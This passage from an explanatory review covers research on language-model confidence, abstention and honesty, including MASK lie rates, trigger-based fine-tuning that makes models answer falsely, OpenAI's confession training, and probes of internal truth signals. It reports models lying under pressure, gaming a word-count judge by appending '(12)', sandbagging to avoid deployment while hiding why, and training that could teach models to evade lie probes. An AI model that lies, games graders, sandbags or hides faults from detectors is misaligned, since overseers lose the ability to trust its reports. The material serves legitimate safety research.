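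An earlier attempt to train one model for every threshold failed. It put a randomly chosen target t in each prompt and applied Kalai and colleagues' penalty, but the model's error rate stayed the same whatever the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to one step in GRPO, the division of each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that six of eight sampled answers are right and two are wrong:

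| Target t | Penalty | Advantage of a wrong answer before division | Standard deviation | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.87 | −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.5 | 4.33 | −1.73 |

After the division, an error counts the same at both targets. The size of the penalty still affects the result only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

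He and colleagues removed the division. The largest penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers also multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)^b and raised b from 0 to 1 during training. This factor is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it is still best to answer when p is above t. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%.

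So the model learned to respond to the target, but it didn't meet the highest one. If it had answered only questions it had more than a 90% chance of getting right, its accuracy on them would have been above 90%. Its accuracy was 81%, so it was still answering too many questions.

Trained abstention can also depend on irrelevant wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow confidence thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered about 1% of the questions. When it was also asked to reply in a few words, it answered more than 93%.

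### What disagreement between samples reveals

The safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' experiment is a simple version of semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aim to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). The method has three steps:

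1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained for this task.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers.

If seven answers fall in one group, two in another and one in a third, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, even if they are worded differently. An ordinary entropy calculation would count the different wordings as uncertainty.

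Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. A classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.687 and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Semantic entropy needs no labeled examples, but its grouping of answers by meaning can go wrong. In one case it separated answers that gave a full date from an answer that gave only the year, so the model appeared uncertain although the answers were compatible.

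The method can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues mention misconceptions learned from the training data as one source of such errors. In the SimpleQA experiment, the agreement check missed about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

Inflated logits make this failure more common. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time. The probability that all ten samples are wrong is then 11%. Doubling the logits raises the wrong answer's share to 94% and the probability of ten wrong samples to 55%. A similar loss of variety may explain why semantic entropy did no better than chance in the tuned models that Huang and colleagues tested.

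Semantic entropy also has a version that counts samples instead of using token probabilities, which not all users can see. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read all its logits, but users of a hosted model see only what the provider returns. GPT-4 returned no probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, though it did by the time they published. A user without token probabilities can still count samples or ask the model to state its confidence, but can't apply temperature scaling to the original logits.

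### Questions that nobody can answer

Anyone who sets a confidence threshold for abstaining assumes that the question has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that lack a definite answer, for example because of a false premise or a missing fact. One is about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but it leaves out the dog's weight. A model also counts as abstaining if it points out the problem or asks for the missing fact.

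They tested 20 models, and larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained when they should have 24% less on average than the chat models they were made from. The drop extended to math and science, the subjects the reasoning models had trained on. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and on one set of math problems it abstained less well.

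The Tülu 3 checkpoints help separate the effects of each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, although fine-tuning made it much worse when the context left out a necessary fact. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then lowered abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correctness leaves models poorly prepared for questions with no correct answer. But when Huang and colleagues tested answerable questions, high-confidence errors increased at every stage, including DPO. A model can therefore get better at recognizing unanswerable questions while becoming more overconfident on answerable ones.

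The reasoning models often expressed doubt while they worked, then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer might catch more of these cases, but in AbstentionBench it also led to more false alarms. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025. An automatic judge decided what counted as an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

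### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold can come with a statistical guarantee even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user chooses a maximum error rate α and a risk δ that the method fails to achieve it. The method then works as follows:

1. Collect cases with human verdicts (about 500 in most of their experiments) and record the judge model's verdict and confidence on each.
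2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before this limit exceeds α.

The upper limit makes the method cautious when data are scarce. With δ = 0.1, five errors in 100 accepted cases, an observed rate of 5%, give an upper limit of about 9%. To establish an error rate of at most 5%, the method needs 45 accepted cases with no errors, or about 185 with five errors.

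When the first judge isn't confident enough, the system passes the case to a stronger and more expensive model, and abstains if the last one isn't confident either. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that order, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different splits of the data:

| Method | Summaries: share judged | Summaries: runs with at least 90% agreement | Chat replies: share judged | Chat replies: runs with at least 85% agreement |
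|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full method | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate nearly always missed the target error rate on chat replies. Fitting the threshold to the observed error rate met the target in only about half of the runs, because the observed rate falls below the true rate by chance about as often as it falls above it. The full method met the target in about 91% of runs, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% set by δ = 0.1.

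The guarantee holds even when confidence scores are poor, but the system can then decide fewer cases. Jung and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's token probability with agreement among several simulated annotators, each based on a few examples of human verdicts. For GPT-4 on one set of chat replies, this raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723.

Conformal abstention is a related family of methods. According to Jung and colleagues, conformal methods usually control the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Their method instead limits the chance that the particular set in use leads to too many errors. Both guarantees concern the average accepted case, so the error rate can still be much higher for one type of question.

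The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by having the judges compare texts by models that were absent from the calibration set. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though the judges themselves stayed the same.

If the judge is trained further, the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. If the training doubled the logits in a two-option task, a threshold of 0.95 would start to accept cases with error rates of up to 19%. Running the new model on the calibration cases and recalculating the threshold fixes this. The human verdicts remain valid because they don't depend on the judge. However, if the calibration cases were part of the new training data, the model will probably do better on them than on new cases, and the upper limit will be too low.

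Frequent updates also raise the chance that at least one threshold fails. If a developer sets a new threshold from fresh data for each of ten updates, and each threshold has a 10% chance of failing (δ = 0.1), there is a 65% chance that at least one fails. A developer who updates a model often would need a smaller δ, which requires more labeled cases or more abstention.

### From one answer to a long task

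When an agent carries out a task in many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time. For a 95% chance of success, each step has to be right 99.74% of the time.

Inflated confidence does more harm in a long task than in a single answer. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each a choice between two options, and training has doubled the logits. A step reported at 99.74% confidence is then right 95.2% of the time. Multiplying the reported confidences gives a 95% chance of finishing the task without an error, but the real chance is 37%.

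The steps in a real task are seldom independent. An agent may notice a mistake when a program fails its tests, so the product can underestimate its chance of success. But if the agent misreads the request at the start, it can follow the wrong plan sensibly and with high confidence at each later step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that overconfident mistakes by one component pass directly into the next, and that measuring calibration only on the final answer misses them.

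The harm from an error also differs from step to step. Reading the wrong file does little harm, while deleting it may do a great deal. If a wrong deletion is 1,000 times as bad as interrupting a person, then under the threshold rule the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.9%. Testing that threshold takes far more data than testing one at 95%. To establish an error rate of at most 0.1% with δ = 0.1, the developer would need about 2,300 comparable actions without an error, and would have to repeat the test after every round of training. Requiring a person's approval every time may be simpler for rare and irreversible actions.

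## Can confidence show whether a model is being honest?

An agent that asks for help whenever its confidence is low can still mislead the people it works for. Suppose a program it wrote fails the tests, but the agent reports that they all passed. It may give every word of that report a probability close to 100%, so no confidence threshold would make it ask for help.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

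Accuracy and calibration depend on whether a model's answers match the facts, while honesty depends on whether the model says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends others to accept as true. People still debate whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so the paper uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

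Accuracy doesn't show whether a model is honest, because honesty depends on whether it says what it believes. A model that repeats a misconception it believes is honest, while one that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and says "Canberra" to mislead is dishonest, even though its answer is correct. A well-calibrated model can also lie. If a model knows the answers to 100 questions, lies on 30 of them and gives every answer 70% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, because 70% of its answers are correct.

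Honest and dishonest answers can both have high or low output confidence:

| | High output confidence | Low output confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Asked for the capital of France, the model gives "Paris" 99%. | Asked for a little-known person's birthday, the model offers its best guess, which has a probability of 2%. |
| Insincere | Under instructions to deny a known defect in a product, the model gives "No" 99%. | Asked to invent a survey result for a press release, the model writes "73%", one of many figures it might have used. |

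A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token after a given prompt. It tracks belief only if training has made the model write what it takes to be true. Cross-entropy doesn't ensure this, because it rewards predicting the training answers accurately, whether or not they are true. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on examples in which every question that mentions a certain name has a false answer. The loss is lowest when the model assigns 100% probability to the false answer whenever a question mentions that name. If the model can fit these examples perfectly, longer training keeps raising the logit of the false answer, just as it would for a true one.

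### Lies under pressure

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) separates honesty from accuracy. It has about 1,500 examples, each built around a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement.
2. Ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
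3. Have another language model extract the position taken in each reply, and compare the statement with the belief.

The MASK benchmark counts a mismatch between a model's statement and its belief as a lie. It measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, including requests for disinformation, partial drafts that already contain falsehoods, and conversations in which the model has already said something false.

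Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on MASK. Among the ten best known, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current ones. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The second correlation is weak evidence that scale makes models less honest. MASK counts a lie only when a model has a consistent belief, so a small model that knows little has fewer opportunities to lie.

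A developer who measured calibration only with neutral questions could miss all of these lies. But MASK doesn't record output confidence, so it can't show whether the models were less certain when they lied.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also contradict its usual answer without any apparent reason to lie. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in seven open models. They selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in two slightly different settings, one where a child asks for help with a school project and another where two students prepare for a test they only need to pass. Some of the answers were now wrong.

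The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 50% in the base version of Mistral-7B, and at least 90% in the instruction-tuned version. This fits the other evidence that training after pretraining inflates confidence.

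For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, the two settings shared 27% of their confident errors, compared with 4% for random selections of errors of the same size, so these errors were not just noise.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked whether the models had the knowledge by steering them, which means changing their internal activations while they answer. Steering can bring out the right answer only if the model has stored it. It removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models could otherwise answer, but less than 8% of the errors on questions they could not.

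These answers contradict the model's beliefs under MASK's working definition, but the experiments don't show an intent to mislead. In the student setting, a wrong answer may even be a plausible continuation of the dialogue. Any method that compares statements with beliefs would flag such errors along with lies, so it would help catch mistakes but provide little evidence of motive.

### Does uncertainty give a lie away?

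A lie need not have higher entropy than a true answer. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so a model that lies about it can give the same answer in all ten samples, with an entropy of zero. If the model lies by inventing a statistic, ten samples may produce ten different figures, with an entropy of 2.30, but honest guesses about an unfamiliar statistic would scatter in the same way.

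Semantic entropy is also weak at detecting sincere misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that focuses on them. With five samples per question, average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers that read the model's internal activations reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92.

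Few studies have tested whether output uncertainty reveals deliberate falsehoods. The most direct is *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), which gave three open models scenarios from three collections, including MASK and DeceptionBench. Some system prompts asked for a correct answer and others for a false one. Another language model used the reasoning and answer to judge whether each response was deceptive. Even without a request for anything false, the judging model classed 8% to 57% of the responses to MASK and DeceptionBench as deceptive.

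Average token probability was a poor sign of deception, because uncertainty rose in some models and fell in others. The models' comments on their own answers were more useful.

### Stated belief and commitment

Asad and colleagues asked models to give two ratings after each answer, both on a ten-step scale. Stated belief is how likely the answer is to be correct. Commitment is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. The two usually go together in a sincere answer. When a prompt asked for a falsehood, stated belief fell more than commitment. For Qwen3-32B on one collection, stated belief fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

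Low stated belief in an answer identified deceptive responses with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood and up to 0.89 when it had not. The 0.99 is less impressive because a model that has just followed an instruction to answer falsely has an obvious reason to rate its answer as false. But belief stayed low when the researchers showed the same model the question and answer again without the original instruction.

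The AUROC of 0.89 is more relevant to oversight, but it may partly reflect how well the method detects errors in general. The language model that judged deception was also given the correct answer, and it normally labeled any matching response as not deceptive. Flagging responses the model has little belief in would also flag honest guesses.

Commitment is closer to what persuades people than the chance of being correct is. In 78% of pairs of deceptive responses, annotators said they were more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. A single confidence rating may mix commitment with the chance of being correct, so a question about confidence should specify that it means the latter.

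Stated confidence and token probability can also differ in an honest model. For example, the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues encourages a model to settle on one answer while stating its real doubts about that answer.

Stated belief does not reveal dishonesty in some models that have trained on falsehoods. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name or a morning timestamp. They kept six combinations of model and trigger that behaved as intended and collected 877 false answers. Some of the models rated these answers as very likely to be correct. In those models, training had raised both the probability of the false answers and the stated belief in them, so neither measure could be used to detect the falsehoods.

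### Reading truth from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Researchers train it on labeled examples, such as true and false statements, and then use it on new ones. Because it doesn't depend on what the model writes, it may still work when output confidence has become unreliable.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained truth probes on pairs of statements that differ only in the answer. In one pair, the television personality Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). The false answer is always true of someone else, so the probe can't rely on the wording alone. They measured probe error as 1 minus AUROC.

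They compared the OLMo 3 base models with later versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference training, and then the rest of the developers' training:

| Model | Labeled statements | Probe error, base model | Probe error, later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1 million | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 |
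| OLMo 3 32B | 1 million | 0.072 | 0.062 |

With a million labels, the three later versions of each model had probe errors within 0.002 of one another, so nearly all of the improvement came with SFT. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models also had lower probe errors than their base models at all seven sizes. Longer pretraining reduced the error even more. For OLMo 3 7B, it fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first pretraining stage and about 0.11 at the end of pretraining.

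These results contrast with those for output confidence in the Tülu 3 models, where high-confidence errors increased at every training stage. The comparison is indirect because the model families differ, but it suggests that training can make truth easier to read from a model's internals while making its output probabilities less trustworthy.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found more evidence that the internal signal survives further training. For each of several Llama and Mistral models, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. The resulting direction was very similar in base models and their further-trained versions, and the direction from one could be used to steer the other. They also examined "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's certainty by shrinking its logits. These neurons were largely the same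 before and after this training, so they don't explain the change in confidence.

### A confident error with no answer behind it

If truth is readable inside a model, one might expect to find the right answer behind each confident error. Huang and colleagues looked for it. For 500 confident errors in each of two models, they checked where the first token of the correct answer ranked among all tokens:

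| Model | Well-known facts: median rank | Well-known facts: in the top five | Obscure facts: median rank | Obscure facts: in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 46% | 42 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 56% | 16 | 28% |

The correct answer often ranked close behind the model's answer for well-known facts, but it was usually far down the list for obscure ones, so the model probably didn't know those.

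Huang and colleagues conclude that the models don't secretly retain the correct answer, and they cite probes on the activations in support. But the probes they report predicted whether a confident answer was right or wrong, not whether the model retained the correct one. They did this fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the layer, in the base version of Mistral-7B and 0.74 to 0.80 after ten epochs of direct preference optimization (DPO). In a separate test on confident answers from the instruction-tuned version, output entropy had an AUROC of 0.69, and agreement among ten samples only 0.54.

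The two findings are compatible because rejecting a wrong answer takes less knowledge than producing the right one. Someone who can't name a film's director may still be fairly sure that a friend's guess is wrong. A probe needs only some trace of such doubt in the model's activations, but the correct token can rank highly only if the model has a good idea of the answer.

The studies also used different test cases. Wu and Wei tested their probes on statements they supplied themselves, about facts of all kinds, while Huang and colleagues selected cases in which the model had already failed. A probe can be accurate overall and still do no better than chance on facts the model hasn't learned. Suppose it picks the true statement in 95% of pairs about facts the model has learned and in 50% of pairs about facts it hasn't. If a tenth of the pairs are of the second kind, the probe is right in 90.5%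 of all pairs.

Huang and colleagues' probes may have had an easier task in one respect. Their right and wrong answers belonged to different questions, so a probe could do well partly by detecting obscure subjects. Wu and Wei's pairs prevent this because both statements in a pair are about the same subject.

Neither study tested lies. In principle, a probe could expose a lie by classifying a statement as false when the model asserts it with high confidence. A sincere misconception would be harder to catch, since its activations may resemble those for a true statement. According to Asad and colleagues, Cooney and others found in 2026 that lie detectors based on activations or token probabilities performed much worse on models trained to lie than on models instructed to lie.

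### Training models to report their own faults

Developers can also train a model to admit what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a system message with a request for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the honesty of the confession. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower that reward.

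In tests meant to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those without misbehavior. If a test provoked misbehavior 40% of the time, for example, the model would have failed to confess in 11% of the cases where it misbehaved. OpenAI reports that nearly all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed. Confessions are therefore least useful for errors that a model makes with high confidence.

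*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader earns more. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and a judge can easily check this. If the judge believes an honest confession more than 50% of the time and a false denial only 50% of the time, confessing honestly earns more, even though the judge is fallible.

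The argument depends on false denials being less likely to convince the judge than honest confessions. If a false denial convinces the judge 95% of the time and an honest confession 90%, denial earns more. This could happen with subtle faults, because a judge might have to redo the whole task to discover that "nothing went wrong" is false. A more capable model may also be better at predicting which denials the judge will accept.

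In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that a newer version of the training made full confessions more common in most tests. They became less common only in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most cases where the model didn't fully confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

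Other researchers have tried supervised training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each, the model gives a right or wrong answer and then says truthfully whether it was correct. The aim was to make the model admit hidden objectives too. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. It detected all seven implanted behaviors, while an earlier method missed some and described wrong ones instead. The adapter made about half as many false reports as the earlier method, but it still made some, so its self-reports need independent confirmation.

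### When the signal becomes a training target

A signal that reveals dishonesty can lose its value if developers train against it. Suppose a lie earns one point more than an honest answer, and the developers subtract two points whenever a probe detects a lie:

| Behavior | Reward for the answer | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie that the probe detects | 1 | −2 | −1 |
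| Lie that the probe misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If training penalizes lies that a probe detects, an honest answer earns more reward than a detected lie, but an undetected lie earns the most. Training can therefore raise the reward either by making the model honest or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects its lies. Which of these happens depends on which change is easier for the model to learn.

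In OpenAI's experiment, the researchers deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to satisfy the judge by putting "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words. Its score rose while its true accuracy fell. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest, and by the end the model confessed nearly every failure.

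The separate rewards probably explain the difference. If developers started deducting points from an answer because of what the model confessed about it, the incentive to deny would return. Similarly, a calibration reward encourages honest confidence estimates only as long as the checker's verdicts are right. If the checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model gets the highest reward by stating high confidence in it.

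Training can also distort a signal that nobody is trying to change. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices, none of which included a confidence rating or an instruction to deceive. The model's commitment to its deceptive answers rose, but its stated belief in them did not rise correspondingly. That low stated belief could still serve as a warning, unlike in some of the models trained to answer falsely after a trigger.
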